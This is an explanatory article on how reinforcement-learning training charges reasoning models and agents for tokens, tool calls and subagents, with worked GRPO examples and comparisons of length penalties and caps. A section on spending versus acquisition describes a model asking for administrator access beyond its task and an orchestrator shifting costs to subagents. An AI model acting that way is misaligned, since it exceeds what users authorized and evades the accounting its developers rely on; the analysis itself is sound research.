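# Charging for compute, tokens and tool calls in the training of reasoning models and agents

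## Why trained models spend, and what it means to charge them

Large language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and each token takes computing time. Searches, code runs and calls to other models use resources too. Many developers now train their models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers can account for resource use in the score by subtracting a little for every token or call, or by giving zero to any attempt that exceeds a set limit. They usually do this because short outputs are cheaper and arrive sooner.

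Charging might also have a safety benefit. A model charged for resources throughout training might be less likely to gather more than a task needs, or it might only learn to write less. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how training uses a score to change the model.

### From a score to an update

The training discussed here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes as fine-tuning on feedback that a program can produce automatically, such as one bit for whether the final answer is correct. It suits mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests. The model makes one complete attempt, called a rollout, and a checker gives it a reward. In the simplest setup, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin,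 2026) formalizes, the reward is zero at every token before the last, and the last token receives all of it. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish the step that solved the problem from a digression.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, because the problem may have been easy. Training needs to know how much better or worse a rollout did than could be expected, and that difference is its advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, finds it by sampling several rollouts of the same task and scoring them against each other. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

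$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model produces four rollouts for one mathematics problem. Rollout A is right and 400 tokens long, B is right and 1,600 tokens long, C is wrong and 400 tokens long, and D is wrong and 1,600 tokens long. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The training program then raises the probability of every token in A and B and lowers the probability of every token in C and D, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from moving those probabilities. The updated model attempts new problems and the cycle repeats. If all four rollouts had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem.

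Groups are larger in real training runs. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16. The latter is the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In the small example, A and B have the same advantage, although B used four times the resources.

### Why outputs lengthen when tokens are free

The best-known case of growth in response length is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its reward had one part for a correct answer and one for correct formatting. It had no cost term, which is a part of the reward that falls as the model uses more tokens, calls, money or time. During training, the model's average response grew steadily to thousands of tokens, and its score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

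The obvious explanation is that writing more gives a model more chances to reach the right answer. It can check a line, find the mistake and try another route, and a 0/1 reward is as high for a correct answer on the third try as on the first. *DeepSeek-R1* reports more reflection and more exploration of alternatives as training went on, along with a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait". For the first 8,200 of 10,400 steps, DeepSeek stopped every rollout at 32,768 tokens. It then raised the limit to 65,536, and both response length and accuracy jumped. That is what one would expect if the old limit had been cutting off solutions that needed more room, though this was a single run with no comparison run.

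Suppose an attempt of $n$ tokens ends in a right answer with probability $p(n)$. With a 0/1 reward, the expected reward is $p(n)$, so more text is better as long as $p(n)$ keeps rising, however slowly. Even 10,000 more tokens that raise the chance of success from 90.0% to 90.1% increase the expected reward. A charge of $c$ per token changes the expected reward to $p(n) - cn$. If returns diminish, the best length is then the one at which another token adds exactly $c$ to the chance of success. Training only drifts toward this length, by trial and error.

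Some of the growth may have nothing to do with better reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced part of it to the original GRPO objective, which divides each rollout's contribution to the update by that rollout's length. In the four rollouts above, each token of C, the short wrong answer, gets a push of −1/400, or −0.0025, while each token of D, the long wrong answer, gets −1/1,600, or about −0.0006. A longer wrong answer is therefore penalized less per token. Among the right answers, each token of A, the short one, gets four times the positive push of each token of B, the long one. The combined pressure is toward short right answers and long wrong ones.

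Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all or nearly none of the rollouts get right. They called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", and compared it with the original by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics. Responses lengthened under both methods as the reward rose, but only under the original did they keep lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Wrong answers on the test sets were also substantially shorter under Dr. GRPO. The lengthening therefore seems to have two causes, only one of which Dr. GRPO removes.

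Papers disagree about how much the division by length matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same diagnosis by a separate analysis, and found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both right and wrong answers than when it learned from right ones alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found wrong answers longer than right ones under GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The effect can be slight, at least early on. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO took wrong answers from 281 tokens to 295 and left right answers at 212, on only 100 grade-school problems. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little effect in GRPO, because right and wrong samples roughly balance within a step, and that it does more harm in GSPO, a later relative of GRPO, where right answers dominate the update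 and responses shrink. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length. This may be shorthand, but it makes it hard to say how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses the division explains.

Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote words suggesting self-correction, such as "wait" and "Aha", before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote such passages more often, but the responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

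When training doesn't charge for tokens, responses can get longer or shorter, depending on the task, the model and what else is in the reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that median length fell during the training of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO shortened its responses to almost nothing, because terse answers already earned the reward. When the reward also included reasoning quality but no length penalty, responses grew without limit and training became unstable.

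### The kinds of charge

The table shows how the main charges on length affect the four rollouts. Each cell gives the reward and, in brackets, the GRPO advantage before any division by length. The charge rates are invented for illustration.

| Rule | A: right, 400 tokens | B: right, 1,600 tokens | C: wrong, 400 tokens | D: wrong, 1,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+1.00) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
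| Price of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens | 0.96 (+1.11) | 0.84 (+0.87) | −0.04 (−0.87) | −0.16 (−1.11) |
| Same price, right answers only | 0.96 (+1.13) | 0.84 (+0.86) | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.00) |
| Hard cap at 1,000 tokens | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Bonus of 0.2 for the shortest right answer | 1.2 (+1.17) | 1 (+0.81) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.99) |

The simplest charge subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit used. When the unit is the token, this is a length penalty, and it favors shorter responses over longer ones among both correct and incorrect answers. A hard cap is cruder because it can cut off a response that would have been correct, which then gets the same advantage as a wrong one. A bonus for the correct response that uses the least favors it over other correct responses but ignores how much the incorrect ones use.

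A length penalty applied only to right answers is a gated penalty. It keeps a short wrong answer from scoring better than a long one, but it does nothing to limit the length of wrong answers. In the training run in *Residual Advantage* (2026), which used a reward of this type, right answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens on average, while wrong ones climbed to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the cap. This is only one run, and the gate may not be the only reason for the gap, since harder problems tend to produce both longer attempts and more failures.

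Agents, meaning models that act through software over many steps, can also be charged for tool calls and subagents. A tool call is a request to an outside program such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and a developer can subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each one. The calculation is the same as in the table, with calls in place of tokens, but a search may bring in information that the model could not get by thinking longer. An orchestrator is a model that divides a task and assigns the parts to subagents, which are other models or copies of itself. The developer can charge for the number of subagents, the total tokens they write, the money they cost or the time until the last one finishes. If the developer charges only for the orchestrator's own tokens, the orchestrator could keep the charge low by giving all the long work to subagents.

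### Spending and acquisition

The idea that such charges bear on safety goes back to an argument older than language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he counted acquiring resources among them. His recurring example was a chess-playing robot, which would have a reason to get more computing power and money because both would help it play better. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general claim its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. Philosophers have since disputed how much follows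 from this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses supports a version strong enough to justify fears of catastrophe. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim but doubts that it predicts much.

A charge might counter the tendency because the argument for it assumes that resources cost the agent little. Bostrom says so in a footnote about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Having made them, it could go on gathering resources indefinitely to recheck its count, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Each further check adds almost nothing to the chance of success, so even a small cost would outweigh it. This is the same trade-off as the token price, $p(n) - cn$, with resources in place of text. On that reading, a developer who charges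 a model for what it uses supplies the cost that the paperclip agent lacked.

Spending means using resources the model already has permission to use, while acquisition means obtaining resources, access or permissions beyond those. Suppose a user gives a model an allowance of 50,000 tokens for a task. In one rollout, the model solves the task with 20,000 tokens of working and gains no new resources, access or permissions. In another, it writes only 200 tokens, asking for administrator access to the machine. If the user agrees, the model can now read other people's files and change its own limits. Such a request may be proper, for instance when the task is to install a driver. It counts as acquisitive behavior when the access goes beyond what the task needs or what the user has authorized.

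With a penalty of, say, 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, the long solution loses 0.20 of its reward and the request loses 0.002. If the new access lets the second rollout also reach a right answer within a few hundred more tokens, that rollout gets the higher reward, and GRPO makes the request more likely. A length penalty can therefore discourage using tokens and encourage acquiring access in the same update. To discourage the request, the reward would have to include a penalty for the access itself, and the effect would still depend on how that penalty compares with what the access saves.

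*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists resource acquisition and efficiency separately. Its chess robot breaks into computers to get more processing power, and it also improves its search algorithm to waste less of what it has. On this account, we should expect a system that seeks resources to also use them efficiently, so a model's short outputs are weak evidence about what it would do if offered more resources.

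Charges on tool calls are harder to set than charges on tokens, because a call can acquire access as well as spend resources. A flat charge per call is the same whether a model merely spends the call to open a file the user has pointed to or acquires access by opening a file of passwords to reach a server outside its task.

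## Penalties for every token

Without a penalty on tokens, a model can keep lengthening its answers to questions it has already mastered. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, tracked simple questions that the model answered correctly on its first rollout. The model's responses to these questions kept growing as training continued.

To penalize such tokens, a developer has to decide how long is too long. A thousand tokens is a lot for a simple sum and very little for an olympiad problem, so the best-known length penalties depend on how each rollout compares with a reference length, rather than applying a flat penalty per token. The choice of reference affects what the model learns.

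### What counts as long

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, use the shortest and longest rollouts in the group. For a rollout of length $\ell_i$ they compute

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

The length reward $\lambda_i$ is +0.5 for the shortest rollout and −0.5 for the longest. A right answer receives $\lambda_i$, while a wrong answer receives the smaller of $\lambda_i$ and 0, so a wrong answer can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short. The training program adds this value, multiplied by a weight, to the reward for correctness.

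Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each right answer with the mean length of the right answers to the same problem:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\,\bigl(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{\ell - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}$$

The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and standard deviation are calculated from right answers only, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A right answer of average length loses $\alpha/2$, and a very long one loses almost $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ is below 1, any right answer still gets a higher reward than any wrong one.

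Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, take the reference length from the prompt. They add an instruction to think for $n$ tokens, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and train the model on

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. They call the resulting model L1-Exact. This isn't strictly a cost term, since the model also pays for using too little: if the prompt asks for 2,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 500, it loses 0.45. Aggarwal and Welleck then trained the model further, into L1-Max, with a reward that treats $n$ as a maximum:

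$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\bigl(\alpha(n - \ell) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\bigr)$$

Here "clip" limits the value to between 0 and 1. A correct answer exactly on budget gets 0.5, a shorter one gets more, and a longer one gets less.

The next table applies these formulas to one group of four rollouts. The weight of 0.4 for Kimi k1.5 and the 2,000-token target for L1 are invented, and the L1-Max row assumes the same $\alpha$ as L1-Exact.

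| Reward | Right, 1,000 tokens | Right, 3,000 tokens | Wrong, 1,000 tokens | Wrong, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5, weight 0.4 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| L1-Exact, target 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| L1-Max, target 2,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

When a penalty measures length against the model's other attempts, each update favors the shorter answers, however short they have all become. If every rollout in a group is right, lengths of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get the same rewards as lengths of 1,000 and 3,000 under both Kimi k1.5's formula and Arora and Zanette's. Shortening every answer doesn't raise the average reward, because the average right answer gets about $1 - \alpha/2$ at any length. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, which has a natural stopping point, a relative penalty stops shortening answers only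 when short ones fail so often that the lost reward outweighs the gain from brevity.

L1 uses a fixed reference, and its length control worked fairly well. Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a small reasoning model, for 700 steps with the exact formula to produce L1-Exact, then for 120 more with the maximum formula to produce L1-Max. On mathematics tests, L1-Exact scored about 1% below the same model trained without length targets under the same 4,000-token limit. L1-Max matched that model, often with far fewer tokens than L1-Exact. When asked for short answers, L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four tests with 720 tokens per answer, while a model of the same size without reasoning training averaged 41.0% with 752 tokens. Average lengths were within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but individual answers missed it by more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%. On other subjects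 the average error was 20% to 40%.

The Korean company NAVER used both L1 rewards to train a larger model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact formula and about 100 with the maximum formula, on budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A developer can also penalize length only when a response nears the token limit. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) applies no penalty to a right answer of up to 12,000 tokens, then raises the penalty steadily to a full point at 14,000. Using this penalty instead of interruptions, which stop the model's thinking at a set length, didn't improve performance in a comparison at a scale of 16,000 GPU-hours.

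### The same long answer, rewarded and then discouraged

The effect of a penalty depends on the other rollouts in the group. In the Arora and Zanette row of the table, $\alpha = 0.4$ and the right answers have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000, so $z$ is −1 for the 1,000-token answer and +1 for the 3,000-token one. The sigmoid turns these into 0.27 and 0.73, and the rewards are $1 - 0.4 \times 0.27 = 0.89$ and $1 - 0.4 \times 0.73 = 0.71$. With two zeros for the wrong answers, the group mean is 0.40. The GRPO advantages are then about +1.21 for the short right answer, +0.76 for the long right answer and −0.99 for each wrong one. Training makes the 3,000-token answer more likely despite the penalty, because its reward is still much higher than a wrong answer's.

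If the model gets better at the problem, all four rollouts may be right, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. The rewards are then 0.89, 0.89, 0.71 and 0.71, with a mean of 0.80. The short answers have an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, so training now discourages a 3,000-token answer that earns the same reward as before. If right answers split evenly between these two lengths, the advantage of the longer ones turns negative when about 88% of the rollouts are right.

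A gated penalty therefore pushes hardest for shorter answers on problems the model already solves. If the model never solves a problem, every reward is zero and the penalty has no effect. If it solves a problem only once in a group, there is no other right answer to compare that one with. Developers would mostly want this, since *Ring-Zero* found the waste in solved problems.

Arora and Zanette saw the same pattern. They took two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them for only 100 steps. A penalty of $\alpha = 0.2$ saved 77% of tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 22% on the much harder AIME 2024, compared with the same training at $\alpha = 0$. For the 7B model, $\alpha = 0.1$ cut answers on the MATH benchmark from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by only 1%, while $\alpha = 0.2$ cut answers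 on AIME from about 14,000 to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by only 2%. At $\alpha = 0.4$, the strongest setting, length fell quickly but accuracy dropped more than at the other settings. The penalty does not account for all of the shortening on MATH and AIME, because answers there got shorter even at $\alpha = 0$.

GRPO makes the length pressure on solved problems hard to control. It divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and when every answer is right, the only variation comes from the length penalty. In the all-right group above, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.05 would change the rewards from 0.89 and 0.71 to 0.99 and 0.96. The division would still produce advantages of +1 and −1, so a penalty eight times weaker would give the same update. Arora and Zanette noticed this and left the division out. They used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which subtracts from each reward the average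 reward of the other rollouts. The advantages in the all-right group are then about ±0.12 at $\alpha = 0.4$ and ±0.02 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so lowering $\alpha$ does weaken the update. When they put the division back as a test, length fell rapidly and accuracy fell with it.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same failure more widely: under GRPO with a length penalty, accuracy often collapses early in training as responses shrink. One precaution is to introduce the penalty late. Kimi Team and colleagues first trained without it, then applied it for the rest of the run. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also begins with a warm-up that rewards only accuracy and format. The warm-up, which had a 4,096-token limit, shortened responses by itself, and the later penalty shortened them further while preserving accuracy on MATH500, a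 set of 500 competition problems. Another precaution is to limit the extra reward a correct answer can get for being short, which *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports for a model named Light-R1.

Arora and Zanette also prove that their penalty need not reduce accuracy, but only under strong assumptions. The proof treats the model as a table in which training can set the probability of each complete response separately, and it assumes that the table contains at least one correct response to every problem. Training can then put all the probability on the shortest correct response. A real model has to reason its way to the answer, and may no longer find it if it skips steps. The proof shows that the reward has the right maximum, but not what happens as training moves toward it.

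### Whether wrong answers should pay

Arora and Zanette's formula and L1-Max are gated on correctness, so a wrong answer earns zero at any length. L1-Exact is ungated, because it penalizes missing the target length whether or not the answer is right. Kimi k1.5 is in between, since it penalizes long wrong answers but gives short ones no bonus.

A length penalty that applies whether or not the answer is correct can put brevity ahead of correctness. L1-Exact subtracts 0.0003 from the reward for each token by which an answer misses its target length, so a right answer that misses by 3,400 tokens loses 1.02 and scores below a wrong answer that hits its target. Such misses should be rare with targets under 4,000 tokens, and Aggarwal and Welleck's accuracy results show little sign of harm.

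Hard problems are a more common concern. Suppose all four rollouts are wrong, two with 1,000 tokens and two with 3,000. A gated penalty has no effect. With Kimi k1.5's length reward, the short failures get 0 and the long ones get a negative reward. GRPO would turn these into +1 and −1 whatever the length reward's weight, so the model would learn only to give shorter wrong answers. That saves tokens but discourages the long attempts that might eventually have found a solution.

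On the other hand, a model that isn't penalized for long failures may produce more of them, as in the *Residual Advantage* run described earlier. A failed replication of group filtered policy optimization (GFPO) also suggests this. GFPO shortens outputs without an explicit penalty by sampling many rollouts and training only on the shortest. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, by Daisuke Nohara and colleagues, reports an attempt to reproduce it by keeping the 8 shortest of 16 rollouts. On both models they tried, outputs grew longer than in a comparison run with no length control. They suspect that discarding long rollouts removed the long wrong ones from training, so the model never learned to avoid them, but they didn't test this separately.

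A possible compromise is to penalize wrong answers lightly. Adaptive length penalty (ALP), one of the methods that Nohara and colleagues compare, penalizes every rollout, but the penalty per token shrinks as the model's success rate on the problem falls, down to a small minimum.

### Two faults in mixing length with correctness

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, argue that simple length penalties lose accuracy because of how group-based training combines the two parts of the reward. They analyze a flat, gated price: a right answer of $\ell$ tokens earns $1 - \gamma\ell$ and a wrong one earns 0. If $n$ of $G$ rollouts are right and the right ones have a mean length of $\bar{L}$, then the advantage of a right answer, before any division by the standard deviation, is

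$$A_i = \left(1 - \frac{n}{G}\right) - \gamma\left(\ell_i - \frac{n}{G}\,\bar{L}\right)$$

The first bracket rewards correct answers, and rewards them more when they are rare. The second bracket compares the answer's length with only a fraction of the mean length of correct answers, because wrong answers count toward the group average but add no length to it. Peng and colleagues call this "dilution of the length baseline".

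With right answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, two wrong answers, and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the formula compares each length with 1,000 tokens, although the right answers average 2,000. The advantages are 0.5 for the short answer and 0.3 for the long one. Measured against 2,000 tokens, they would be 0.6 and 0.4. Dilution therefore lowers both advantages by 0.1, which weakens the reward for being right, but the gap between them stays at 0.2, so the preference for brevity is unchanged. Peng and colleagues conclude instead that dilution exaggerates the length penalty.

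A fixed penalty per token also reduces the reward more on hard problems, because they need longer solutions. At $\gamma = 0.0001$, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, while a 500-token answer to an easy question loses only 0.05. The formulas from Kimi k1.5 and from Arora and Zanette largely avoid this by comparing the lengths of answers to the same problem.

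Peng and colleagues' remedy is Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA). It computes a correctness advantage over the whole group and a length advantage over the correct answers only, multiplies the length advantage by the share of rollouts that were correct, and subtracts the result from the correctness advantage. The multiplication weakens the length penalty on hard problems. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models on 2,470 competition problems and tested them on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025. The table gives averages over the four tests, with the change in tokens from the starting model.

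| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill: accuracy | Tokens | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.0% | 6,612 | 72.5% | 4,522 |
| RLOO, no length control | 68.1% | 6,061 (−8%) | 72.5% | 4,182 (−8%) |
| GRPO with a flat price | 64.6% | 4,747 (−28%) | 68.3% | 2,981 (−34%) |
| ThinkPrune, a 4,000-token cap | 66.7% | 4,590 (−31%) | 72.1% | 3,824 (−15%) |
| TLMRE, a non-linear penalty | 66.8% | 6,205 (−6%) | 71.0% | 3,431 (−24%) |
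| DDCA | 68.5% | 4,908 (−26%) | 72.2% | 3,095 (−32%) |

TLMRE is probably Arora and Zanette's method, since the initials match their paper's title, though Peng and colleagues credit it to a different paper. DDCA has the best balance on both models. The claimed saving of about 60% on easy problems holds only for DeepScaleR, which fell from 1,700 tokens to 672 on GSM8K. The other model fell from 1,683 to 1,211, or 28%.

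The flat token penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest test. DeepScaleR's answers to GSM8K problems shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On AIME 2025, its accuracy fell only from 31.1% to 27.5%. Peng and colleagues say that a fixed penalty is too weak to remove waste on easy problems, but these figures suggest the opposite. The training used ordinary GRPO, whose division by the standard deviation would explain the results. When every rollout is right, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so setting it lower doesn't weaken the pressure to shorten answers.

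Peng and colleagues also removed each half of DDCA in turn, using the DeepSeek model. Without the scaling for difficulty, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the model's starting level. Without the separate comparison among right answers, it fell only to 25.4%, and accuracy on MATH500 rose slightly, from 86.2% to 86.5%. AIME has 30 problems, so a difference of 1.1 points is about a third of a problem. If dilution makes the length penalty too strong, this second version would be expected to write fewer tokens than full DDCA, but it wrote more on both tests. The evidence for the mismatch with difficulty is therefore better than the evidence for dilution.

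### Charging for particular steps

All of these penalties score a response as a whole. In the worked example's group where every answer was correct, each 3,000-token answer had an advantage of −1, which GRPO applies to every token in the answer. If the model found the solution in the first 2,000 tokens and used the last 1,000 to check the same sum three times, training discourages the useful working along with the repetition.

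A simple way to target the penalty better is to apply it to words that tend to mark the unwanted text. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models from the software company JetBrains, describes a penalty on words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The more of these a right answer contains, the smaller its reward. Near the end of training, the average response to a mathematics problem contained 0.6 such words, against 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Per 1,000 characters, the figures were 0.21 and 0.75. Together, these figures imply that responses were also about 70% shorter, so penalizing a few words seems to have removed much of the text around them. The model may also have learned to do some of the same checking without those words, which a word count can't detect.

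Mellum2's penalty is based on particular words but lowers the reward for the whole response. A stepwise penalty instead lowers the advantage only on the tokens of the unwanted step. In the example above, the 2,000 tokens of working would keep their credit and only the repeated checks would lose it. A developer could also make the penalty depend on the phase of the solution, for instance by applying no penalty until the model first reaches its final answer and the full penalty after that.

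It is hard to decide which steps are wasteful. A check that finds no mistake looks useless afterward, but there was no way to tell beforehand. If one check in twenty catches an error that would have made the answer wrong, each check is worth 0.05 of a reward on average, and penalizing the nineteen that find nothing will teach the model to stop checking. A penalty on the whole response is less precise, but it doesn't require anyone to judge individual steps. Responses that skip the check are wrong slightly more often, which lowers their average reward for correctness.

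### The length at which accuracy peaks

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the models, training data and limits all differ. Nohara and colleagues trained models in one setup with ALP, Arora and Zanette's penalty, and DRPO, which gives shorter right answers more weight in the update. They tried each method at several strengths. For comparison, they also trained with GRPO and DAPO, which have no length control. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that divides by the total tokens in the group instead of each rollout's own length. They plotted accuracy against average output length.

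For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating R1, accuracy on mathematics peaked at an intermediate length, and a moderate penalty gave better results than either a strong one or none. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no such training, the first version of the paper reported that accuracy rose with length and that stronger penalties always made results worse. The researchers suggested that this model still had to learn to reason through long, exploratory attempts. That would also be a reason to delay the penalty, as Kimi Team and colleagues did.

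The version of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning covers more models and adds code generation. It reports that performance peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and code. However, on AIME 2025, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base kept improving over the whole range of lengths tested. Performance on harder tests may peak at longer lengths.

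The peak remained for the DeepSeek model when the evaluation limit was doubled from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, which suggests that it didn't arise merely because long answers ran into the limit. It also remained when runs were compared after equal training time, in which the models with short outputs had completed more steps. This suggests that the peak didn't arise merely because those models had processed too little text during training.

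Accuracy declines at long lengths because the model's answers become more scattered, which is not quite what the word "overthinking" suggests. The researchers sampled up to 64 answers to each problem and found that, beyond the peak, the most common answer was right at least as often as before. For example, a model might give the right answer in 30 of 64 attempts and spread the other 34 over a dozen wrong ones. A user who takes one answer would be wrong more than half the time, but the most common answer would be right. The best length therefore depends on how people will use the model, and someone who plans to sample many answers and take a vote should use a smaller token penalty. When outputs were too short, the most common answer was also wrong more often, as one would expect if the model had stopped before working the problem out.

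A small charge per token can raise accuracy as well as reduce token use if a model trained without one writes past the length at which accuracy peaks. If accuracy always rose with length, any charge that shortened outputs would lower it. Nohara and colleagues found that both GRPO and DAPO trained the DeepSeek model to write past its peak. GRPO's division by each rollout's length can't be the whole reason, because DAPO doesn't use it. A reward of 0 or 1 for correctness doesn't credit text that lowers accuracy either, so the cause is still unclear.

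## Hard limits on length, and how they differ from prices

A hard cap stops an answer at a set length instead of penalizing it for being long. Every training run has some cap, if only because memory is limited, so developers have to decide how to score an answer that reaches it.

### Scoring an unfinished answer

The simplest choice is zero. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, cut each rollout $Y$ at the limit $L$ before the checker looks for an answer:

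$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{clip}(Y, L) \text{ contains a correct answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Giving every unfinished rollout a reward of 0 treats sound reasoning and nonsense alike. Suppose a model solves a problem by the same method twice, once in 7,900 tokens and once in 8,100. With a cap of 8,000, the first rollout gets 1 and the second gets 0. GRPO then makes the method more likely because of the first rollout and less likely because of the second, although they differ only in wordiness. *DAPO* (2025), the paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that introduced the GRPO variant of that name, describes this as reward noise.

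*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined responses that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had failed to finish within 8,192 tokens. Averaged over four sets of mathematics problems, 23.2% of these responses already contained the right answer, and in those responses about 61% of the text came after it. A reward of zero is partly justified, because the model should have stopped. But GRPO applies the same negative advantage to the reasoning that found the answer.

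*DAPO* tested two alternatives to a flat punishment. One is to mask truncated rollouts, which means leaving their tokens out of the update. The other is a penalty that ramps up near the limit:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0, & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[4pt] -1, & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

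Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $L_{\max}$ was 20,480 tokens and $L_{\text{cache}}$ was 4,096. An answer of up to 16,384 tokens therefore loses nothing, one of 18,432 loses half a point, and one of 20,480 loses a full point. The training program adds this penalty to a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A right answer that just fits gets about 0 and an unfinished one gets −2, so the drop at the limit is two points, the same as without the ramp. The ramp helps by penalizing answers that get close to the limit, so fewer of them should reach it.

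In *DAPO*'s experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO reached 30% on AIME 2024. Masking raised this to 36%, a looser clipping rule to 38%, the ramp to 41%, and two further changes to 50%. The changes were cumulative, so the gain from each might have been different in another order.

A drawback of masking is that it never penalizes a model for rambling up to the limit. *VL Norm* (2025) tried both of *DAPO*'s methods on a 3-billion-parameter model learning Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and found neither effective. Masking gave the longest responses and the ramp gave the shortest.

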